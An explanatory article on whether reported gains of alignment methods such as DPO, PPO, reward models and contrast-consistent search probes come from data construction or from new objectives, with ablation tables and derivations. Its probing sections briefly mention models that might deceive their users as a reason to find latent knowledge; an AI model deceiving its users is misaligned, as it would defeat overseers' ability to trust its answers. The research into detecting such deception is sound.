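# Data construction or a new objective: what explains the reported gains of alignment methods

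## What does it mean to credit a gain to the data or to the objective?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Much of the field's published work consists of methods, such as ways to train a language model on human judgements or to tell from a model's internals whether it treats a statement as true. A paper that introduces a method usually reports a gain, which is the difference between the method's score on a test and a stated reference score.

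The method behind a reported gain nearly always combines an objective with data construction. The objective is the quantity the method optimises, such as a loss function (a measure of error to minimise) or a reward (a measure of success to maximise). Data construction covers every choice about the examples the method learns from, including their sources, pairing, labelling, filtering and balance. Researchers often change both at once. For example, contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for finding a model's internal representation of truth without labels, introduced both a new loss function and a new way of pairing inputs, and many readers credited the gains to the loss.

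### The methods

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the score for a text of $n$ tokens as

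$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T}x_j$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$ and $w$ holds the weights. Bürger and colleagues, in an experiment that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes, ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and trained a linear classifier on what they recorded. At layer 12 it judged test statements with 94% accuracy. Such a score shows that the information is present in the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, warn that what follows from its presence is a separate matter.

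A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually build it from contrast pairs, which are two versions of one input that differ only in the property of interest. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common methods: taking the difference between the activations of a single pair, averaging the differences over many pairs, or taking the first principal component of the differences (the direction along which they vary most).

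The remaining methods change the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses. Preference methods start from a preference pair instead: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the one that a human or an AI judge preferred. Developers train a reward model on such pairs so that it can score any response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the standard loss for one pair as

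$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected response, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises a language model against those scores. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and applies the loss above directly to the language model. The score of a response becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable the response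 is under the current model than under a frozen reference model, usually the starting one. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale.

### A method as a pipeline

All of these methods have the same six stages. The data stage consists of collecting, pairing, labeling and filtering examples. The template puts fixed wording around each example before the model reads it. Preprocessing prepares the data or the activations, for example by subtracting a mean. The last three stages are the objective, tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and evaluation (a test with a reference score).

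Every stage can change the final score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, separately on 14 preference datasets. The model averaged 56.8 across the test suite after SFT. After DPO, its average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset, with the same loss function each time. Templates can have an even larger effect. Lambert reports that prompt formatting alone can reduce a model's test score from 60% to nearly zero.

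The training data also determine what a probe finds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann showed truth probes fail on something as basic as negated statements. One explanation is that the probes had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training examples. If so, it is not obvious how a better loss on the same examples could have separated that feature from truth.

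A hypothetical paper has a title that names its new loss. The old method scores 60, and the new method, which changes both the data and the loss, scores 72.

| | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60 | not run |
| New data | not run | 72 |

If the old loss would score 71 on the new data, the data explains nearly all of the gain. If the new loss would score 71 on the old data, the title is right to credit the loss. If both missing scores would be 61, neither change achieves much alone and the gain depends on combining them. The published numbers are consistent with all three explanations, so the title's claim is a judgement rather than a measured result.

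Filling in one missing cell is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much the score drops. Running every cell is a factorial design. A matched-data comparison is closely related to an ablation and tests two objectives on identical data, templates and preprocessing. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) ran one for steering in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, splitting a steering method into the construction of the pairs, the formula that extracts a vector from them, and the way of adding that vector to the model. To isolate the formula, they built every vector from 128 pairs, used the same pairs for each formula, and added every vector in the same way. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also uses the same contrast pairs for its own method and all the methods it is compared with.

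Even a matched comparison can go wrong in many ways. Deshpande and colleagues count 14 adjustable settings in a steering experiment. One of their four formulas is the same as another, except that the vector is rescaled to length one. The two vectors point in the same direction, but at the same nominal strength they push the model by different amounts, so a careless test could report that one formula is better when only the size of the push differed.

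Outsiders cannot always test the combinations of data and objective that a paper leaves out. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that people often cited reward models as central to performance, although developers had published very little about how they trained or evaluated these models.

### Four findings that are easy to run together

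A reattribution is a later finding that a reported gain came mainly from a part of the method other than the one its authors emphasized. Four different kinds of result can be mistaken for a reattribution, and they support different conclusions.

The simplest possibility is that the data caused the gain. In the invented paper, this would mean that training with the old loss on the new data gives a score of 71. Anyone could then get the improvement by using the new dataset without changing the loss.

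Sometimes a gain comes from the template or the preprocessing. The examples may be the same as before, though people tend to credit these gains to the data. Suppose a researcher builds pairs by adding "yes" to one copy of each question and "no" to the other. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations may be the added word. Subtracting each set's mean removes that difference, and a probe that had looked useless may start to work. It is worth separating preprocessing gains from data gains because this fix takes one line of code, whereas new data can take months to label.

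A third possibility is that the baseline was weak because it was badly tuned or badly measured. DPO came out in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no clearly influential model used it for months. The models that changed this, including Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, used the same loss but depended on finding a lower learning rate. If a rival loss had beaten DPO at the older, higher rate, its gain would have shrunk once someone retuned DPO. The part of the gain that disappeared would have been due to the poorly tuned baseline, so no part of the new method should get credit for it.

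Finally, the objective may have caused the gain, but only with certain data. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on which version of another part is used. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the original tests of that method all used datasets balanced between the two answers, and that imbalance can make the method fail. The loss may still have contributed to the original gain, but it needed balanced data, a condition the original paper met without testing.

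Only the first two of these are reattributions under the definition above. Correcting a weak baseline reduces the gain, and finding an interaction means the gain holds only under certain conditions. A tally that counts all four together will overstate how often the data are the real cause.

### The share of a gain

Most re-tests take the new method, swap the new objective for something simpler, keep the rest, and see how much of the gain survives. A ratio expresses the result:

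$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{alternative} - \text{reference}}{\text{new method} - \text{reference}}$$

A share of 100% means the simpler alternative does as well as the new method, and 0% means it does no better than the reference. The share can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

If training with the old loss on the new data gives a score of 69 in the invented paper, the share of the gain credited to the data or to the objective depends heavily on the reference, even though the two scores being compared stay at 69 and 72.

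| Reference | Its score | Calculation | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 19 / 22 | 86% |
| The old method as published | 60 | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| The old method after better tuning | 66 | 3 / 6 | 50% |

The share that survives without the new loss is hard to interpret unless its reference point is given. The top row measures from random guessing, so it shows how much of the method's total ability survives. The bottom row measures from the published baseline, so it shows how much of the reported improvement survives. Both are legitimate, but the top row makes the new loss look less important. The bottom row is usually the fairer test of a paper's claim, as long as the baseline was sound.

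Small gains make the ratio unstable. A one-point error in the alternative's score moves the share by one divided by the gain, which is under 5 percentage points in the top row and about 17 in the bottom row. This also happens with real results. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO and DPO from the same SFT model on several datasets, which lets us calculate the share of PPO's gain over SFT that the simpler DPO recovers. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written responses with AI-assigned ratings, SFT scored 56.8, DPO 61.0 and PPO 62.2, so the share is 78%. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences, it is 91%. On pairs from the website StackExchange, PPO gained only 0.5 points and DPO lost 0.1, so the share is −20%. That figure is close to meaningless, and the raw scores are more informative.

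A high share for the data shows only that most of the gain did not require the new objective, given the rest of the pipeline. It doesn't show that the data produced the gain alone, because the alternative method also used an objective, and the data would have had no effect without one.

### Where data and objective overlap

So far the two have looked like separate boxes, and for some methods they are. For others the line is partly a convention.

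Consider a loss that gives some examples more weight than others. A weight of zero deletes an example, and a weight of two duplicates it. More generally, drawing examples with probability proportional to their weights gives the same average update, up to a constant, as weighting them inside the loss. DPO contains a weight of this kind. In the gradient that Lambert derives, each pair's contribution carries the factor

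$$w = \sigma\big(r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)\big)$$

where $r$ is DPO's own score. If the model already puts the chosen response ahead by 4 units, $w$ is about 0.02. If it puts the rejected response ahead by 4, $w$ is about 0.98. The misranked pair counts roughly 55 times as much. A researcher who went through the dataset and threw out the pairs that the model already ranks correctly would be doing something similar by hand, and would call it data filtering. The remaining difference is that DPO's weights shift as the model learns, while a filter applied once stays put.

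In rejection sampling, developers have the model write several responses to each prompt, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and run SFT on them with the usual loss. All the feedback enters through the choice of examples, but the reward model used to choose them was itself trained with a preference objective.

An objective presented as new may also be equivalent to an existing one. Preference losses are commonly a function of the gap between the scores of the better and the worse response, $\ell\big(s(x,y^{+}) - s(x,y^{-})\big)$. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) notes that methods with very different derivations may have equivalent objectives. If two equivalent objectives give different results in practice, the difference must come from another part of the pipeline.

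The hardest case is on-policy data: responses sampled from the model in training, as it trains. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the losses for SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

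The symbol under each $\mathbb{E}$ shows where the responses come from, which is an outside distribution $\pi_\beta$, such as human writers, for SFT and the model $\pi$ itself for RL. The factor $A$ is positive for responses that are better than the average for their prompt and negative for worse ones. The RL formula therefore differs from the SFT formula in its data source and its use of negative examples, and what people call the objective includes both differences.

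Shenfeld and colleagues studied why RL erases fewer of a model's older abilities than SFT does. They compared algorithms that differed in whether they trained on the model's own responses and whether they used negative examples. Models that trained on their own responses forgot less, and negative examples had no discernible effect. The researchers also ran plain SFT on responses from a model that had already been through RL, and this matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. By the definitions used here, that result favours data construction, although collecting those responses required running RL first.

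In a matched comparison, "the same data" may refer to just the labelled data. Ivison and colleagues write that they used exactly the same data for DPO and PPO, but they add in a footnote that PPO also trains on responses it generates along the way. The comparison therefore cannot show whether PPO's 1.2-point lead on UltraFeedback comes from its objective or from those extra responses.

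## Did the loss function or the contrast pairs make unsupervised probing work?

Probing allows a cleaner comparison than preference training because a probe leaves the language model unchanged, so researchers can train probes with several objectives on the same stored activations. They have done so repeatedly for contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Burns and colleagues wanted to find a model's representation of truth without labels because models trained on human text and ratings can pick up human errors, and people cannot label questions they cannot answer.

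### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question, the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", without recording which is true. The researcher then runs the language model on both texts and keeps the activations at the last token, $\phi(x^+)$ for the "Yes" text and $\phi(x^-)$ for the "No" text.

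To remove the effect of the differing last word, CCS normalises each half of the dataset separately:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \frac{\phi(x^+) - \mu^+}{\sigma^+} \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \frac{\phi(x^-) - \mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

$\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the "Yes" texts, and $\mu^-$ and $\sigma^-$ are the same for the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that subtracting the means is necessary for CCS to work, while dividing by the standard deviations matters less.

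A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability of being true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\theta$ is a direction, $b$ is a learned constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ without a superscript is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

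The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. The total loss is 0.01 for a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for a pair scored 0.9 and 0.9.

The probe classifies a question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. The loss does not determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations on the test set and kept the better one. This choice uses one bit of information from the labels.

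### Simpler objectives on the same pairs

Burns and colleagues also tested two alternatives that work on the differences $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$. One projects the differences onto their top principal component and classifies each pair by the sign of its projection. The other searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. It resembles linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to separate labelled groups, but needs no labels. The averages cover five models and ten datasets, with about nine prompt templates per dataset.

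| Method | Accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly (zero-shot) | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Top principal component | 69.2 | 4.7 |
| Two-cluster search | 69.8 | 4.3 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

Calibration moves the decision threshold so that the model gives each answer half of the time.

Emmons argued from these figures in 2023 that the new loss might not be very important. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) summarise the argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the simpler methods are 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance.

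That percentage divides one raw accuracy by another, as if a useless probe would score zero. On a two-way question a useless probe scores about 50. The share of the gain recovered, measured from three possible references, is:

| Reference | Its score | Top principal component | Two-cluster search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 91% | 93% |
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 76% | 83% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 50% | 65% |

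The simpler methods keep over 90% of CCS's above-chance accuracy, so the CCS loss isn't needed to find a truth-related direction in these data. But the CCS paper's headline result was a 4-point gain over calibrated zero-shot, and the principal component recovers only half of that. Emmons's argument is therefore a strong explanation of why the probe works but a weaker one of why it beat the baseline.

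The gap is also only about two points. An appendix table in the same paper gives 70.1 and 70.2 for the two simpler methods on ordinary prompts, which would raise the bottom row to about 73% and 75%. The gap also varies by model. The principal component beat CCS by 2.5 points on RoBERTa but trailed it by 4.8 on T5. On a sixth model, T0, the principal component scored 58.9, compared with 77.6 for CCS and 76.7 for the two-cluster search. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

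The second reported advantage of CCS was its resistance to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The two-cluster search also improved, from 80.0% to 83.4%, so this advantage did not depend on the CCS loss either.

One more difference between the methods could have explained the gap. CCS learns a bias $b$, and the simpler methods use a fixed threshold of zero. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) show in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the bias cancels at the moment of classification:

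$$\sigma(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x^+) + b) > \sigma(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x^-) + b) \iff \theta^T\big(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\big) > 0$$

All three methods therefore classify by the sign of a projected difference and differ only in the direction $\theta$. The bias could still affect which direction training finds, but Burns and colleagues' comparison does not test this because it has no row for CCS without a bias.

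### The principal component also depends on consistency

The simpler methods are less different from CCS than they look. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the projections of the two halves of a pair onto a direction of length one. Normalisation makes the average of each equal to zero, so the variance that the top principal component maximises is

$$\text{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \underbrace{E[(s^+)^2] + E[(s^-)^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\; 2E[s^+s^-]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

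The first part is large when both scores are far from zero. The second is large when they have opposite signs, as they should for a statement and its negation. A pair with scores of 2 and −2 contributes 8 + 8 = 16, while a pair with scores of 2 and 2 contributes 8 − 8 = 0. Schouten and Bloem (2025) use this expansion in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* and credit it to Belrose and colleagues.

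Principal component analysis (PCA) on paired differences still favors confidence and consistency, so Farquhar and colleagues go too far when they write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely. Burns and colleagues' table compares two formulas for confidence and consistency, and PCA does nearly as well as the formula it replaces. The comparison does not show that an objective without that preference would also do well.

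The consistency part enters the principal component because the researcher subtracts one half of each pair from the other. Whether that subtraction belongs to the objective or to preprocessing is partly a matter of convention, but it requires pairs. The CCS loss also takes two inputs, so researchers can't run it on unpaired statements. This rules out a full factorial design, which would have to test the new loss on the old kind of data. Researchers could run an older clustering method on unpaired statements, but the table doesn't include that test, since every unsupervised probe in it uses pairs. The table shows that the loss is largely replaceable. It is reasonable to infer from these results that the pairs are essential, but they don't measure this.

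### Taking the loss apart

Schouten and Bloem tested the two terms of the loss separately, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They chose five datasets on which CCS works well and trained 30 probes from different random starts on each. Full CCS averages 95.6% across the five datasets. The confidence term alone averages 93.8%, so adding the consistency term raises the average by less than 2 points. The consistency term alone averages 65.4%.

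Burns and colleagues included the confidence term to rule out a probe that always answers 0.5. Schouten and Bloem instead ruled out that probe by fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing directions in which the training activations do not vary. The consistency term alone still averaged only about 64%, so the confidence term must also do something else.

Their explanation is that a direction can have a tiny consistency loss while carrying no information. If the activations barely vary along it, both scores are close to zero, so both probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to about one. The confidence term steers training towards directions with high variance, which PCA also finds. On the film-review dataset IMDB, probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

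Schouten and Bloem therefore proposed measuring consistency relative to variance. In the notation above, one version maximises $-2E[s^+s^-]$ alone, and the other divides it by $E[(s^+)^2] + E[(s^-)^2]$. Both are eigenvalue problems, which have exact solutions and need no random starting point. The authors compared them with CCS and PCA on nine datasets, taking activations either from the answer itself or from the full stop after it. Averaging over the datasets gives:

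| Token | CCS (median run) | Top principal component | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 84.0 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Full stop | 83.6 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

PCA recovers 95% of CCS's gain over chance at the answer token and 56% at the full stop. Three datasets cause almost all of the drop. On one of them, statements about which country a city is in, PCA scores 51% and CCS scores 98%. The second principal component scores 97% there, so the differences contained the right direction, but another direction had more variance and became the first component.

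The choice of objective hardly matters when the activations come from the answer, but it matters a great deal when they come from the full stop one token later. Burns and colleagues' main prompts ended with the answer, so Emmons's comparison came from the setting most favorable to PCA. The bias term cannot explain the gap between CCS and PCA at the full stop, because Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes had no bias term.

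### Other losses on the same pairs

Fry and colleagues came at the problem by designing new losses. Their main one has a dial:

$$L = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the average of $(s^+ - s^-)^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$ is the average of $(s^+ + s^-)^2$. At $\lambda = 0$ the loss is PCA on the differences. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, it mostly penalises pairs whose scores don't sum to zero. The value of $\lambda$ that best imitated CCS was always at least 0.9, so PCA and CCS are near opposite ends of this family of losses.

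The researchers tested each loss on five datasets, using activations from three models. They treated UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, separately from its decoder, which writes the output.

| Activations | CCS | PCA | Random direction | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
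| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

PCA scores higher on average, but either method can lead by a wide margin on a particular model and dataset. On the topic dataset AG News with DeBERTa, CCS scored 50.0 and PCA 82.5. On Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, CCS scored 94.0 and PCA 76.8. The objective clearly changes the result in these cases, but neither method is consistently better.

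PCA and CCS reach similar averages but find different directions. The average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.17, compared with 0.78 between directions from repeated CCS runs.

Fry and colleagues' best loss averaged 75.6, but they chose $\lambda$ for each dataset and model by its accuracy on labelled training examples. CCS and PCA were not tuned this way, so the formula cannot account for all of the 4.5-point lead over CCS. Fry and colleagues conclude that the exact loss is not essential and that the paired training data drive the success of CCS. The averages support the first conclusion, but the comparison again cannot test the second, because every loss in it used pairs.

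### Pairs that differ in more than truth

If the pairs do most of the work, then flaws in the pairs should matter more than flaws in the loss. Farquhar and colleagues begin with a proof that the loss cannot identify truth by itself. Take any property $h$ that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss vanish:

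$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

A probe for that property has as low a loss as a perfect truth probe. The proof does not show that such a probe can be linear or that training will find it. The probe that training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, and the researcher influences that by constructing the examples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to film reviews and reading the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one test, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at judging the reviews fell to about 50% for CCS, PCA and k-means clustering. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random start.

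A second test was closer to real text. Each prompt stated a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have tracked Alice's view, or only whether the last word of the text matched the word Alice had used. Exactly one half of each pair has that match, just as exactly one half is true. The pairs therefore contrasted two properties at once, and no loss based on negation can distinguish the one the researcher meant from the other.

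The choice of loss did matter in a third test, where the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, through worked examples in which she answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the runs with CCS, whose loss was designed around truth, gave Alice's wrong answers on company texts, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct ones.

Ordinary changes to the template also changed the scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the researchers added an instruction to interpret each question literally, with the largest gains for PCA and k-means. The pattern was less systematic in other models. A probe that had found the model's knowledge should not need that instruction, and the researchers had no principled reason to prefer one wording over another.

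Real datasets can contain distractions of this kind by accident. In COPA, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, and CCS does little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem's method returns a ranked list of directions instead of a single one. On COPA, the top direction separated unhappy events from happy ones, such as guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. The pairs differed in sentiment as well as truth, and sentiment was more prominent. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, several directions tended to score about equally well, which gives researchers a way to spot a faulty set of pairs.

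### Normalisation and label balance

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains why normalisation can remove the signal along with the distraction. Suppose a true text has a value of 1 along the truth direction, a false text has −1, and "yes" is the right answer to a fraction $q$ of the questions. The "Yes" texts then have a mean of $2q - 1$ and the "No" texts have a mean of $1 - 2q$. After each group's mean is subtracted, the "Yes" value minus the "No" value in a pair is $4(1 - q)$ when the answer is "yes" and $-4q$ when it is "no".

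With balanced data, these differences are 2 and −2. If 90% of the answers are "yes", they are 0.4 and −3.6. The signal for the "yes" pairs, which are now the majority, is a fifth as large, so noise that was harmless before can flip their sign. If every answer is "yes", the signal disappears, and neither CCS nor PCA can find it.

The post tested this on two of the original datasets by removing examples with one of the answers. The loss of accuracy became considerable at a 20/80 split on IMDB and at a 10/90 split on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets, so mild imbalance may do little harm. But severe imbalance is likely in the uses that matter for safety. For example, if an overseer asks whether each of a thousand proposed plans would be catastrophic, almost every answer should be "no".

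Balancing a dataset exactly requires labels, which the method was supposed to do without. The method therefore succeeded in the original tests partly because labels were used to balance the data, and changing the loss would not have removed this dependence on labels.

### Random directions and control tasks

The random directions in Fry and colleagues' comparison are the closest measure of what the data contribute without an objective. An untrained direction averages 63.9% accuracy on the normalised pairs, which is 66% of CCS's gain over chance. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger found that random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Part of this accuracy comes from the scoring rule, which reverses the answers of any probe that is right less than half the time. Much of the rest must come from activations in which truth is so prominent that many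 directions partly capture it.

One of the CCS researchers replied to Roger that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. This is a fair objection to calling the training unimportant, but it is weak evidence that the CCS loss in particular matters, since PCA removes many of the same errors.

Roger also trained a CCS probe, then trained another that had to be perpendicular to the first, and repeated this 20 times. For UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, so the loss does not single out one direction. He also measured the loss on test questions. A probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.2, and trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that while still classifying well. These probes violated the properties that the loss rewards, so those properties are unlikely to be the reason for their accuracy.

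Probes trained with labels have a related problem, because a flexible probe can score well by memorising its training data, whatever the activations represent. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check and applied it to probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the assignment is arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

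| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe's 0.1-point advantage is poor evidence that its extra layer extracted more information from ELMo, because the large probe can also memorise much more. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe scored higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer.

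*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a control but objects to this one. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real English the word can be a noun or a verb. The task is therefore nothing like language, and the ideal probe for it is a lookup table. Selectivity then measures how easily a probe memorises words, which is only one way a score can mislead.

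Later researchers have designed controls to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues' banana test is a similar control for probes trained without labels.

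### Labels matter more than the type of probe

Across these experiments, labels usually change the score more than the probe's design does. Switching from PCA to CCS raised the score by 2 points in Burns and colleagues' table and lowered it by 2 in Fry and colleagues'. Probes trained with labels scored 12.5 points higher than CCS in the first table and 15.6 points higher in the second, where they had the same form as the CCS probes.

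The clearest example is AG News, where CCS, PCA and four other losses all scored between 51% and 54% on the UnifiedQA encoder, while a linear probe trained with labels scored 95%. The encoder contained information that a linear probe could use, but training with the unsupervised objectives didn't recover it. For GPT-Neo on RTE, even the labelled probe scored only 56%, so a better objective for a linear probe would have helped little.

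The choice of unlabelled examples also matters, but less. Burns and colleagues trained CCS only on Amazon reviews and tested it on the other datasets, where it averaged 71.8%, slightly higher than the 71.2% it reached when trained on each dataset separately. They suggest that simple tasks make good training material because true and false answers are especially easy to tell apart on them.

CCS was meant for questions that people cannot label reliably, so labels are not a general solution. Farquhar and colleagues add that a label records what people think is true, which may differ from what the model represents as true. That difference would matter if a model deceived its users. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on such a model because they knew of no suitable evaluation.

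## Do reward models improve through new losses or through better preference data?

Reward models learn to score responses from human judgements, and the best way to do this is an open question. In matched comparisons on a standard benchmark, most scoring methods come within two points of each other, while changing the dataset has moved scores by 20 points or more. There are exceptions, and most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that only loosely predict the performance of a policy (the language model trained using the reward model).

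### The Bradley-Terry loss and its rivals

The standard loss comes from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices, which gives the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ from the first section. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 units higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 units lower.

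*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out how little data supports each reward score. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, uses the same Bradley-Terry formula to rank 130 models, each with over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a preference dataset, a response typically appears in one comparison. The reward model must therefore score it from features it shares with other responses, and any feature that predicts people's choices, including length, can affect the score.

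There are three main alternatives. The first is regression, in which annotators rate each response separately and the model minimises the squared error of its predicted rating. The second is a model with several scoring heads (output layers), which predicts a separate rating for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity. The third is a model that writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Critique models do not need a different loss, since *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains them under the Bradley-Terry formula by averaging over the reasoning that the model might have written.

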